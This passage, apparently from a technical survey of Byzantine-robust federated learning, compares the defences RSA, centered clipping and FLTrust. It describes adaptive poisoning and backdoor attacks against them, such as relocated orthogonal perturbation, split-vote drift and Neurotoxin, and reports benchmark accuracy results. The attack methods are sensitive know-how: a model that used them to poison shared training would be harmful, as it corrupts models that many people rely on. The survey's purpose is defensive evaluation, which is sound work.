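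In practice, the set of malicious or faulty clients changes from time to time, but not in every round. An attacker may take over a client for a few days, or a software update may break a client and a later one repair it. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) presents DynaBRO, a method that converges at nearly the same rate as with a fixed set if the set changes in at most about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ rounds, or about 100 of 10,000. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of changes.

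Long memory is a weakness when clients recover. With $\beta = 0.99$, a corrupted gradient still has 37% of its original weight in the client's momentum after 100 rounds, so a repaired client keeps sending partly poisoned vectors. With $\beta = 0.9$, the same decline takes about 10 rounds. In the theoretical analysis by Dorfman and colleagues, worker momentum covers about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, while DynaBRO uses only about $\log T$ on average.

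DynaBRO reduces noise with larger batches instead of momentum. In each round, the server draws a number $J$ that is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Clients send gradients averaged over 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ batches. The server aggregates each of the three sets robustly to get $g^0$, $g^{J-1}$ and $g^J$, and combines the results:

$$g = g^0 + 2^J\,(g^J - g^{J-1})$$

The factor $2^J$ compensates for the rarity of large values of $J$. Averaged over the random choice of $J$, the differences cancel in sequence and leave the aggregate for the largest permitted batch. The server thus gets the low bias of very large batches, while the average computation grows only with $\log T$. The error could be large if the clients change during one of the rare long rounds, so DynaBRO also has a filter to guard against this.

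DynaBRO's guarantee assumes IID data and gradient noise that never exceeds a fixed limit. It also requires an aggregation rule whose error shrinks as honest clients' updates get closer together, which centered clipping with a fixed radius does not provide. An operator therefore can't simply add DynaBRO to an existing centered-clipping system and expect the guarantee to hold.

FLTrust scores each client using only the current round, so a repaired client regains its influence at once, but an attacker can also switch clients without losing influence. In RSA, a repaired client's model may be far from the server's, and it pulls the server's model in the wrong direction, by no more than the usual cap, until the penalty has brought the client's model back.

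An attacker can gain influence more easily by creating fake clients than by hijacking real ones. With 1,000 honest clients, the attacker needs 250 fake ones to make up 20% of the total and 1,000 to make up half. RSA and centered clipping limit each client's influence separately, so every fake client adds to the attacker's total influence. FLTrust can withstand a malicious majority in some cases, but not on every dataset under the adaptive attack.

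Registering participants in advance, as Karimireddy and colleagues suggest, is easy when the participants are hospitals or banks, because contracts name them. For an app that anyone can install, the operator has to make additional identities hard to obtain, and should base the assumed fraction of malicious clients on how many identities an attacker could obtain.

### When the server sees only the sum

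Secure aggregation hides individual updates with random masks. Each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every message looks like noise to the server, but the masks cancel in the sum. This protects clients from a server that tries to reconstruct their data, but also hides a malicious update from the defence.

#### Centered clipping

Centered clipping is compatible with secure aggregation only if something forces the clients to clip. In the example round, each client is supposed to subtract the reference point (1, 0), clip the difference and send it under a mask. If M sends its difference, (−30, 40), without clipping it, the server can't detect this. The honest differences sum to (0.2, 0.8), so averaging all the differences and adding back the reference point gives (−4.96, 8.16). This is the same as the plain average, and the server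 can't tell which client caused it.

*RoFL* (2021) adds the missing check by requiring each client to prove that its hidden vector is shorter than a public limit. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing else about the vector, and the server rejects updates without a valid proof. If clients send their differences from the reference point and the limit is $\tau$, the server can use the sum for one iteration of centered clipping. A second iteration would need another exchange of messages with new proofs, because the first moves the centre.

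RoFL keeps updates private even from a malicious server, but it guarantees correct results only if the server follows the protocol. In a student overview, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Deshmukh (2024) adds that limits on update length work less well when an attacker controls many clients or targets groups that are rare in the training data. Hiding updates also rules out repairs such as DeMoA, because they have to store each client's vector.

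#### RSA

RSA is easier to combine with secure aggregation than its original form suggests. For each parameter, the server's update needs only the sum of the signs that show whether each client's value is above or below the server's. Every client knows the server's model $x_0$, so it can calculate its own signs and send them under a mask.

A malicious client might send 1,000 instead of 1. RoFL can also limit the largest entry of a hidden vector, and a limit of 1 restores RSA's cap exactly. A client could still send fractions between −1 and 1, but these would give it no more influence than a proper sign. None of the work discussed here appears to test this combination, and the overhead of the proofs would matter because RSA clients send a message after every batch.

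#### FLTrust

A length limit is not enough for FLTrust because its defence depends on direction. In the example round, M could send (−1, 0), which has the same length as the server update but points the opposite way. This update would pass any length check that the honest clients pass.

To keep FLTrust's formula, each client would have to compute its own trust score, rescale its update and multiply the two. The result $m$ is correct only if it satisfies

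$$\lVert m\rVert^2 = \langle m, g_0\rangle$$

and the client would have to prove this, along with its score, without revealing $m$. The norm proofs in RoFL do not cover this condition. The server would also have to publish its update $g_0$ before the clients reply, which gives every attacker knowledge that Cao and colleagues granted only to their strongest one.

A compromise is to use secure aggregation within small random groups and apply the defence to the group averages. The server then sees group averages, as in bucketing, but no individual updates. With FLTrust, one long malicious update can determine the direction of its group's average, so the honest clients in that group lose their influence for the round. Larger groups give more privacy but let each attacker remove the influence of more honest clients.

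## Later attacks aimed at these defences

The original experiments tested RSA and centered clipping only against standard attacks. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can look for its particular weakness. Özfatura and colleagues did this for centered clipping and cut the accuracy of an image classifier from about 85% to 49% with five malicious clients out of 25.

### What centered clipping fails to check

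Centered clipping measures how far a client's vector is from the reference point and ignores the direction of the difference. Any vector within the clipping radius counts in full, even if it points at right angles to the honest clients' vectors.

Clients can also work out the reference point. The server changes the model by the last aggregate times the learning rate, so a client that has seen two successive models and knows the learning rate can calculate that aggregate.

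Older attacks did not aim at the reference point used in centered clipping. "A little is enough", for example, places its messages near the current honest mean, which may be some way from the reference point. If a message is too far from the reference point, the server shortens the whole difference between them, including the harmful part. It leaves closer messages unchanged. Özfatura and colleagues argue that centered clipping's good results depended on attackers aiming at the wrong point, and so gave a false sense of security.

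Small pushes do lasting damage only if they keep the same direction. In "a little is enough", the cosine similarity between pushes in successive rounds averaged 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with momentum at $\beta = 0.99$. When the researchers reversed the push every other round, a model trained with the trimmed mean converged normally. Worker momentum makes small shifts easier to detect, but it also keeps the reference point steady, which helps an attacker who uses that point to keep pushing in the same direction.

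The resulting attack is called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP). Adding a check on the angle to the last aggregate would not stop it. With a radius of 1, the malicious vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.27 to 0.48 with the reference point, compared with −0.03 to 0.07 for the honest mean. A filter that removed the vectors with the lowest similarity would therefore tend to remove honest clients first.

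### How much accuracy centered clipping lost

The main experiment trained for 100 epochs with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The table gives test accuracy (%) for centered clipping with a radius of 1 and one iteration. Label flipping did little damage, so its column roughly shows the accuracy without an effective attack.

| Dataset and split | ROP, β = 0.9 | ROP, β = 0.99 | "A little is enough", β = 0.99 | Label flipping, β = 0.99 |
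|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 79.3 | 83.8 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 46.2 | 48.9 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 10.7 | 19.2 | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| MNIST, heterogeneous | 95.4 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, heterogeneous | 75.5 | 75.2 | 87.3 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous | 23.6 | 26.4 | 60.8 | 83.0 |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was one or two points at $\beta = 0.99$, while on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the model lost about two thirds of its accuracy. A good result on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on a harder task.

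Poor settings don't explain the losses. At $\beta = 0.99$, a radius of 1 matches Karimireddy and colleagues' 2021 rule for momentum in its averaged form. At $\beta = 0.9$ the rule gives 10, but Özfatura and colleagues left out radii of 10 and above because they found training more likely to diverge at those values.

A smaller radius helps only in some cases. On IID CIFAR-10 with $\beta = 0.99$, reducing it to 0.1 raised accuracy under ROP from 48.9% to 64.8%. On heterogeneous MNIST with the same $\beta$ and a radius of 0.1, accuracy under attack was about 10%, and training failed even when every client was honest. The averaged form divides new gradients by 100 at this $\beta$, and Özfatura and colleagues suggest that, combined with the tiny radius, this makes the model move too little to learn.

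#### Fewer or more attackers

The next table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1 and $\beta = 0.9$ as the number of malicious clients changes.

| Malicious clients out of 25 | ROP, IID | "A little is enough", IID | ROP, heterogeneous | "A little is enough", heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 63.0 | 85.3 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 85.8 | 43.8 | 83.7 |
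| 5 | 46.2 | 80.1 | 23.6 | 60.5 |
| 7 | 34.0 | 54.8 | 24.8 | 35.2 |
| 12 | 31.4 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 13.8 |

One malicious client did limited harm. With two, accuracy on IID data was about seven points lower than under the older attack, even though two clients are 8% of the total and the theorem for centered clipping covers up to 10%. The theorem's constants are too large to rule out such a loss, so the result doesn't contradict it. On heterogeneous data, where the theorem doesn't apply, two malicious clients lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

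With nearly half of the clients malicious, "a little is enough" did more damage than ROP because it can use the wide spread of the honest vectors, while ROP's perturbation is fixed regardless of that spread. ROP was the strongest attack in 56 of 64 combinations of client numbers, momentum settings and aggregation rules.

#### What the attacker needs to know

Özfatura and colleagues assume that malicious clients know all the honest clients' data and can calculate their momentum. Few real attackers could do that, but a separate test suggests that they don't need to, so keeping honest updates secret gives little protection against this attack. The test used a version of ROP that relies only on the last aggregate, which clients can work out. On IID CIFAR-10 with $\beta = 0.9$, this version reduced accuracy to 40.1%, compared with 46.2% for the default version. With $\beta = 0.99$, it reduced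 accuracy to 57.0%, compared with 49.3% for the default.

The researchers also conclude from high training losses that ROP leaves the model at a saddle point. But a steady push could cause the same losses by holding the model where the push balances the honest gradients. Such a point is not a saddle point of the honest clients' loss, because the gradient of that loss isn't zero there. The training loss alone can't show which explanation is correct.

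### Clipping groups in sequence

Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centered clipping, a repair that makes the reference point harder to predict. It works as follows with groups of three.

1. The server sorts the clients by their cosine similarity with the reference point and divides them into three clusters.
2. It forms groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster, so that malicious clients with similar vectors tend to end up in different groups.
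3. It averages the first group and clips that average around the last aggregate. The result becomes the reference point for the second group, and so on until the last group.

Twenty-five clients form nine groups. Only the first group's updates are clipped around a reference point that clients can calculate in advance, and a malicious client doesn't know which group it will be in. Each client takes part in one clipping step, so the computation still grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients.

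The procedure has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. If a group's average is within the clipping radius of the reference point, it becomes the new reference point unchanged, so the last group can determine the whole aggregate. One very long malicious vector in a group can also move the reference point by a full $\tau$, while in ordinary centered clipping one client can move the aggregate by only $\tau/n$.

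In the example round, groups of two could be drawn as C with D, A with M, and B alone. Starting from (1, 0) with $\tau = 1$, the aggregate then ends between 0.24 and 0.98 from the honest mean, depending on the order of the groups. The two worst results occur when M's group comes last. Ordinary clipping ended 0.18 away. An operator who adopts the repair should therefore use a smaller radius than before and test it against both crude and subtle attacks.

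In the CIFAR-10 tests, sequential clipping improved accuracy under every attack on both IID and heterogeneous data. With $\beta = 0.9$, the value its designers recommend, accuracy was nearly as high as without attackers. A version with a second clipping step fully restored accuracy under ROP at every $\beta$, but did about as well as ordinary centered clipping under the other attacks.

The paper's conclusion claims "complete robustness against ROP", but the results support this only for the version with two clipping steps. The tests reused the earlier attacks, so they don't show how well the repair would work against an attacker who had studied it.

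### A 2024 attack on clipping, bucketing and newer defences

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, report breaking centered clipping, bucketing and three newer defences. Their results for centered clipping apply to a simpler method. In their formula and pseudocode, the server shortens each gradient that is longer than a threshold, measuring from zero rather than from a reference point carried over from the previous round, and clients do not send worker momentum.

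The study is still useful for showing how strongly accuracy depends on the threshold. The table gives accuracy (%) on IID CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, when the attacker knows the threshold and the honest gradients. Random guessing gives about 10%.

| Threshold | No attack | 1 malicious client | 10 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| 10 | 66 | 64 | 11 |
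| 100 | 64 | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 10 | 7 |

No threshold both allowed good training and withstood ten malicious clients. At 0.1 and 1, the model learned badly even without an attack, and at 100 or more, a single malicious client could ruin it.

Attackers with less knowledge were almost as effective. At a threshold of 10, ten malicious clients that could not see the honest gradients reduced accuracy to 10%. Attackers that didn't know the threshold did even more damage if they guessed too high, and a single client that overestimated it reduced accuracy to about 10%.

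The result for the overestimated threshold suggests that Yang and colleagues' attack works even when its vectors are clipped, although they explain it as a way to avoid clipping. The server clips vectors longer than 10, but one clipped vector can still add 0.2 to the average of 50 vectors in every round, and this repeated addition causes the damage. A smaller clipping radius would reduce it, and worker momentum makes a smaller radius practical by bringing the honest vectors closer together. The study did not test a smaller radius with worker momentum.

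Bucketing gave no protection either. On FEMNIST, a heterogeneous dataset of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 92% to 10% when 5% of clients were malicious. In a test of different group sizes, accuracy under attack was 3% to 15% with groups of two, five or ten, and 9% to 12% without bucketing. This fits the purpose of bucketing, which brings honest averages closer together but does not tighten the clipping threshold.

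#### Backdoors against the newer defences

The three newer defences include features that an operator might think of adding to centered clipping.

- FLAME clips long updates and then averages only the largest group of clients whose updates have similar directions.
- MDAM has clients send worker momentum and averages the most compact subset of the resulting vectors.
- FLDetector predicts each client's next update from past rounds and removes clients that deviate from the prediction.

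Yang and colleagues tested backdoor attacks against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector. With 20% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded on 79% of trigger examples against FLAME, 81% against MDAM and 84% against FLDetector, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. The attacker knew both the defence and the honest gradients in the FLAME and MDAM tests, but knew neither in the FLDetector test. Without either, the backdoor still succeeded on 63% of trigger examples against FLAME and 80% against MDAM.

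In the MDAM results, worker momentum weakened the backdoor but did not stop it when 20% of clients were malicious. The attack's success rate fell from 91% without momentum to 85% with $\beta = 0.6$, 81% with 0.9 and 71% with 0.99. With 5% of clients malicious, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was at most 14% at every $\beta$.

### An independent test and hybrid defences

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) independently tested ROP against centered clipping in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. They used 30 clients and heterogeneous versions of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and HAR, a dataset of phone sensor readings. They report that centered clipping failed completely under ROP on all three tasks.

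Their attackers could see all client data, a worst-case assumption. According to the paper's formula, the server also clipped the clients' latest updates instead of their worker momentum. The test therefore confirms the weakness of the clipping step on new tasks but probably overstates the damage to the full method. Leaving out momentum greatly increased the damage in experiments by Özfatura and colleagues on IID CIFAR-10, where accuracy under ROP was 22.8% without momentum and 48.9% with $\beta = 0.99$.

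Yue and colleagues propose running several aggregation rules in each round, so that an attack on one of them doesn't determine the result. If the server has reference data, it keeps the aggregate that gives the lowest loss on that data. Otherwise, it treats the aggregates as a new set of updates and combines them with another robust rule.

Both versions kept the average accuracy loss across attacks well below 10% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with 30% to 50% of clients malicious. They also did well when two groups of attackers used different methods in the same round or when attackers changed methods between rounds. They weren't the best defence in every test, but they avoided the severe failures seen in defences that used a single rule.

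The extra computation is modest for a small group of clients. On CIFAR-10, the version with reference data took 1.33 seconds and the version without it took 1.57, compared with 0.30 for Krum. However, the same paper introduces an attack called Trapsetter, which searches for a poorly performing model close to the correct one, and reports that it increased the damage by 5% to 15% over earlier attacks. Like FLTrust, the version with reference data depends on clean examples that represent the task.

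### FLTrust under later attacks

Yang and colleagues write that an earlier attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had already broken many defences, including FLTrust and RSA. Yang and colleagues tested neither, so their claim is not evidence about these two defences. Their table comparing the two attacks covers seven rules from the earlier study, and neither FLTrust nor RSA is among them.

The independent measurements from FLGuard and XFED are better evidence. FLTrust lost little accuracy in FLGuard's tests and a moderate amount, far short of a collapse, in XFED's. XFED's attack is more realistic than the default version of ROP because its attackers need less knowledge and coordination.

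#### Consistent pushes over many rounds

Because FLTrust keeps no record of past rounds, a malicious client can keep a positive trust score and push sideways in every one. FLTrust's formula gives a limit on this push. Let $\delta$ be the malicious fraction, $s$ the average trust score of honest clients, and $c$ the trust score of each malicious client. The malicious clients' contribution at right angles to the server update, as a fraction of its length, is at most

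$$\frac{\delta\, c\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\delta c + (1-\delta)s}$$

With 20% malicious clients and $s = 0.8$, this is at most 0.13. When $s = 0.1$, it can reach 0.48. Honest scores fall towards values like 0.1 near the end of training, so FLTrust is most exposed then. The 0.48 figure applies to an attacker who knows the server update well. Without that knowledge, the malicious clients' scores would probably fall too.

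The root dataset partly corrects such a drift. Later server updates counteract the push if it makes the model worse on the root examples, but not if it leaves predictions on those examples unchanged. A large network can change in many ways without affecting its predictions on 100 examples.

Worker momentum might help here. If noise has lowered honest scores to 0.1 and the model moves slowly, averaging both the server update and the clients' updates over rounds with $\beta = 0.9$ would raise those scores to about 0.68, which would lower the limit on the sideways push from 0.48 to about 0.15. However, clients would need to take part regularly, so FLTrust would no longer suit clients that appear only once. The combination would also need its own test against adaptive attacks.

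Smoothing the trust scores alone may not be enough, since Grad-BANT smooths its weights and still did badly against "a little is enough".

#### Backdoors that agree with the server update

A backdoor responds to a trigger that FLTrust's clean root dataset doesn't contain, so the server update won't necessarily point against the backdoor. If a malicious update has two components of equal length, one in the direction of the server update and one at right angles to it that plants the backdoor, its cosine similarity to the server update is still 0.71, higher than that of many honest clients with heterogeneous data.

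The scaled backdoor in Cao and colleagues' evaluation was a weaker test of this problem because it relied mainly on long updates, and FLTrust rescales updates to remove that advantage. Rescaling also limits a backdoor whose updates keep a good direction, but such an attack can work slowly over many rounds.

Yue and colleagues provide indirect evidence from tests of Balance, a defence that accepts only updates close enough to one the server computes on reference data. They gave it 100 reference examples and tested it against Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that hides its changes in parameters that honest clients hardly alter. Balance did well against several untargeted attacks, but the impact of Neurotoxin exceeded 40% when 20% to 50% of clients were malicious.

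FLTrust might do better or worse, because it compares only directions and weights clients gradually instead of accepting or rejecting them. But it shares the feature that Neurotoxin can exploit, because parameters that hardly change in honest training are also likely to change little in the server update, so they have little effect on the trust score.

### Split votes in RSA

None of the attacks described above targets RSA's update rule, but the rule implies that an attacker could do most damage on parameters where honest clients disagree. Each client votes +1 or −1 on each parameter, so $q$ malicious clients can shift the server's value by at most $\alpha\lambda q$ per round. This shift can decide the direction of the update when honest votes are split, but only slows progress when honest clients largely agree.

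In the example round, the honest clients' votes add up to +4 for the first parameter and +1 for the second. Two malicious clients voting −1 on both would reduce the first total to +2 but turn the second into −1.

Split votes become common as training converges. If each honest client is equally likely to vote either way, four malicious clients among 16 honest ones can decide the direction of about 55% of the parameters in any round. With 20 malicious and 80 honest clients, they can decide about 97%. Malicious clients make up 20% of the total in both cases, but random honest votes increasingly cancel out as their number grows, while coordinated malicious votes add up.

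As in the earlier example with four honest clients, the drift stops if the honest clients' losses curve upwards. If no honest client's gradient exceeds $\lambda$, the regulariser is negligible and every honest loss has curvature $\mu$ in that parameter, the server's value settles at a distance of

$$\frac{q\lambda}{(n-q)\mu}$$

from the honest optimum. With 20% malicious clients this is $\lambda/(4\mu)$, so the damage is greatest in parameters where the loss is nearly flat. Neural networks have many of these. If honest clients offer almost no resistance, only the cap on each round limits the drift. With a constant step size of 0.001, $\lambda = 0.07$ and four malicious clients, that cap allows a shift of 0.00028 per round, or 2.8 over 10,000 rounds, which is large for a single weight in a neural network.

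An attacker needs little information to exert all the influence the cap allows. It receives the server's model in every round and only has to send back values on the harmful side of the model's own. Knowing the honest votes would help the attacker find the parameters on which those votes are split, but it could also estimate the harmful direction from its own data.

None of the attacks in the original RSA tests concentrates on split votes. Dong used a more demanding attack, but against the $\ell_2$ version. The modest losses in that test therefore don't measure the risk to the standard $\ell_1$ version, in which a client can use its full pull on every parameter at once.

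The gradual pulls that Lin and colleagues proposed would slow an attacker that relies on tiny disagreements, but would not stop a persistent attacker, whose pull eventually reaches the same limit of $\lambda$. Reducing $\lambda$ lowers that limit directly but, as usual, increases bias.

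## Comparing the three defences in one test

Accuracy figures from separate studies are not enough to rank the three defences. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 49% with centered clipping in tests by Özfatura and colleagues, but stayed at 80% with FLTrust in tests by Cao and colleagues. The attack on centered clipping exploited a weakness specific to that method, and FLTrust was not tested against it. The two tests also differed in the number of clients, how the data was divided and how long training lasted.

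### What a fair comparison requires

Every defence should train the same model on the same division of the data, with the same share of malicious clients and the same training budget, which covers both computation and communication. Li, Ngai and Voigt ran one set of tests for 6,000 rounds of one batch per client and another for 600 rounds of 50 batches per client. The shorter runs used five times as much computation and a tenth as many messages. RSA clients send a message after every batch, so a comparison that includes RSA should report accuracy at equal computation and at equal traffic.

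The tester should choose each defence's settings once and keep them for every attack. Dong's test of RSA, described earlier, is a good model.

The test should allow worker momentum with every rule, because momentum also helps the median and Krum. If only centered clipping uses it, the test can't separate the benefit of clipping from the benefit of averaging over rounds.

FLTrust has root data that the other two defences lack, which gives it an advantage separate from its formula. The tester can account for this by using the same data to tune the other defences, for instance to choose RSA's penalty weight or the clipping radius. The tester can also train a model on the root data alone to measure how much the clients add, and run FLTrust with skewed root data to measure how much it depends on root data that resembles the clients' data.

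Each test needs a run without an attack and a run of the plain average under every attack. If the plain average withstands an attack, a defence's success against that attack is weak evidence that the defence works. Each defence should also face an attack designed for it, and the tester should report the worst result as well as the average result, because an attacker can choose the attack. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows which differences are due to chance.

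The original papers met these requirements only in part.

| Requirement | RSA | Centered clipping | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings for every attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worker momentum for every rule | No | Yes | No |
| Root data's advantage accounted for | Not applicable | Not applicable | In part |
| Run without an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain average under attack | Yes | No | Yes |
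| Attack designed for the defence | No | No | Yes, but for single rounds |

Cao and colleagues trained one model on the root data alone, but they gave the competing rules no trusted data. Their tables also don't show the spread between runs.

### Eight rules under the same attacks

Li, Ngai and Voigt's 2023 study tested centered clipping but not RSA or FLTrust. Five of the 20 clients were malicious, and clients sent their latest gradients or updates without worker momentum. The table gives accuracy (%) on MNIST with IID data and one gradient per round. In the inner-product attack, $\epsilon$ is the length of the malicious vector relative to the honest mean.

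| Rule | No attack | Inner product, ε = 0.5 | Inner product, ε = 100 | Sign flipping | Label flipping | "A little is enough" | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.1 | 96.2 | 10.3 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 11.4 |
| Centered clipping | 97.1 | 96.2 | 0.8 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 10.1 |
| Geometric median | 96.0 | 77.1 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 96.1 | 90.7 | 89.1 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 94.7 |

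Without an attack and under four of the six attacks, centered clipping matched the plain average to within 0.01 points. It also failed under the same two attacks as the plain average. The clipping radius was probably so large that the server rarely shortened any updates, but Li, Ngai and Voigt give no radius in their description of the method or the set-up. In Karimireddy and colleagues' own test, centered clipping with a radius of 100 withstood far larger noise, so these failures are better evidence about the settings than about the method.

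An average over attacks can mislead. Centered clipping's accuracy averages 66% over the six attacks, but it was above 95% under four of them and about 10% or less under the other two.

The ranking of the rules depends on the data as well as the attack. Without an attack, when each client lacked some of the digits, the geometric median reached 57.6% accuracy and centered clipping reached 96.7%.

On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, centered clipping reached 53.4% without an attack but 80.2% under the inner-product attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$. That attack leaves a plain average pointing in the right direction but shortens it to 62.5% of the honest mean, much like a lower learning rate. Shorter steps may have made training more stable, or the gap may be chance. A single run can't distinguish these explanations, so the comparison needs several seeds.

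Larger batches reduce gradient noise, and they made both centered clipping and the plain average more resistant to the "a little is enough" attack. Worker momentum also reduces this noise, so leaving it out puts centered clipping at a disadvantage.

Li, Ngai and Voigt also introduced a rule, ClippedClustering, which shortens long updates to the median length seen so far in training, groups clients by direction and averages the largest group. It was the most reliable of the eight rules on IID data, and it needs no fixed radius. But the researchers designed an attack against it that, with one gradient per round and heterogeneous data, made training diverge when 15% of clients were malicious. They designed no such attack for the other rules, so the study can't show how the rules' worst cases compare.

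### Mixed attacks and trusted data

Yue and colleagues tested centered clipping alongside several newer defences, again without RSA or FLTrust. No defence was always best, so they ran several in each round and chose or combined the results.

Their tests also include two simultaneous attacks, which most comparisons omit. FreqFed, a defence that groups clients by the slowly varying parts of their updates, withstood Neurotoxin and inner-product manipulation separately, but its grouping step failed when half of the attackers used each. Combining attacks doesn't always do more damage, however. Balance, which compares updates with one computed on trusted data, lost more accuracy to Neurotoxin alone than to Neurotoxin combined with another attack.

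Yue and colleagues' results also show that trusted data alone doesn't guarantee a better defence. Balance and one of the hybrid defences used the same 100 reference examples, but the hybrid did better under three untargeted attacks. One of these was Min-Max, in which the attacker makes its update as extreme as it can while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Under Min-Max, Balance lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than centered clipping, which uses no trusted data. Yue and colleagues suggest that reusing the same few examples may cause overfitting.

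### FLTrust against centered clipping

The most direct comparison is in *SoK*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built FLPoison, an open code library, and tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets. FLPoison includes FLTrust and centered clipping but not RSA. It does include RFA, which has a similar name but is a version of the geometric median.

The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over eight model-poisoning attacks. Clients send a single gradient per round in the rows marked "one step" and train for longer between messages in the others. DnC, another defence, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients whose updates stand out along it.

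| Dataset and training | Data | Plain average | Geometric median | Centered clipping | FLTrust | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step | IID | 71.2 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 95.4 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, one step | Heterogeneous | 47.0 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 88.3 | 66.1 |
| MNIST, longer training | IID | 75.1 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 97.6 |
| MNIST, longer training | Heterogeneous | 56.5 | 44.9 | 62.4 | 90.8 | 74.5 |
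| CIFAR-10, one step | IID | 57.4 | 66.7 | 62.0 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10, one step | Heterogeneous | 51.1 | 63.4 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | IID | 63.5 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | Heterogeneous | 56.8 | 69.6 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 75.4 |

FLTrust did better than centered clipping in all eight rows, by an average of 25 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Its lead was largest on heterogeneous MNIST data. Centered clipping was only four or five points better than the plain average, so again its radius may not have suited the task. The paper doesn't list the individual settings and relies on the code library for them.

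Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust only with clients that took one local step per round. In these results, FLTrust still worked well with longer local training, but it was no longer the best rule on CIFAR-10, where DnC and Multi-Krum did better.

FLTrust also withstood more attackers. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50 on MNIST and tested three of the strongest attacks. FLTrust's average accuracy fell by about 1%, compared with about 20% for FLAME and 35% for Krum.

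#### Backdoors

FLTrust did much worse against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The next table shows how often an attack caused the intended error, averaged over seven attacks. Six plant backdoors, and the seventh relabels examples from chosen classes.

| Defence | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Centered clipping | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| FLTrust | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| Krum | 29.1 | 9.0 |
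| FLAME | 22.2 | 17.9 |

Centered clipping offered almost no protection on either dataset. FLTrust sharply reduced the attacks' success rate on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they still succeeded nearly half the time. Cao and colleagues had measured a success rate of at most 3%, but only for the scaled backdoor. Several attacks in FLPoison also work without scaling.

Krum had one of the lowest attack success rates on CIFAR-10, but its average accuracy under model poisoning was only 60.2%. A test that used only one kind of attack would therefore give a misleading ranking.

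#### Limits of the comparison

Several features of the benchmark favour FLTrust. FLTrust's root data followed the same distribution as the clients' data, and the competing rules did not use it. None of the 15 attacks targets FLTrust's scoring. For example, the benchmark uses the version of Fang and colleagues' attack that was designed for Krum.

The benchmark also omits relocated orthogonal perturbation, the most damaging known attack on centered clipping. Centered clipping might have done worse under that attack, and better with a smaller clipping radius and persistent worker momentum. The tables give accuracy without an attack only as an average over all defences, so they don't show how much of each defence's loss of accuracy the attacks caused.

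Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for some defences on heterogeneous data because training converged slowly. This is a reasonable way to make a method work, but it makes the training conditions less equal.

### Stronger baselines and other test suites

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues argue that researchers can strengthen the trimmed mean and the median instead of designing new rules. On MNIST with 20% malicious clients, their FoundationFL method reduced the trimmed mean's error under the Trim attack from 0.27 to 0.05, which matches FedAvg's error without an attack. In a larger test with 1,000 clients, 30% of whom took part in each round, the error was again 0.05.

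The study compared FoundationFL with ten rules, but not with RSA, centered clipping or FLTrust, so it doesn't show that these three are unnecessary. It does show that a fair comparison needs stronger baselines than the unmodified median. The large test also leaves out a common sampling problem, malicious majorities. It samples 300 clients from a pool of 1,000 that includes 200 malicious ones, so malicious clients practically never form a majority, whereas they sometimes would in samples of ten.

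FoundationFL's theory is weaker than its experiments. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues object to defences that need clean server data, but their convergence proof assumes that the server uses a clean dataset to compute the updates it adds. In the method itself, the server copies a client's update instead.

An operator can build the comparison on existing code. FLPoison contains two of the three defences. *Blades* is another open suite, with built-in attacks and defences and an interface for adding new ones. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) used it to run about 1,500 trials.

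These comparisons mostly use small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about federated fine-tuning of language models. Yue and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues on attacks and defences for large language models. An operator fine-tuning such a model would have to retune the clipping radius and penalty weight, because both depend on the size of the gradients.

### Placing RSA

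None of these studies tests all three defences together. The geometric median is the best available link between RSA and the other two because it has been tested alongside each of the three.

| Pair | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust and centered clipping | Zhang and colleagues | FLTrust more accurate in all eight settings |
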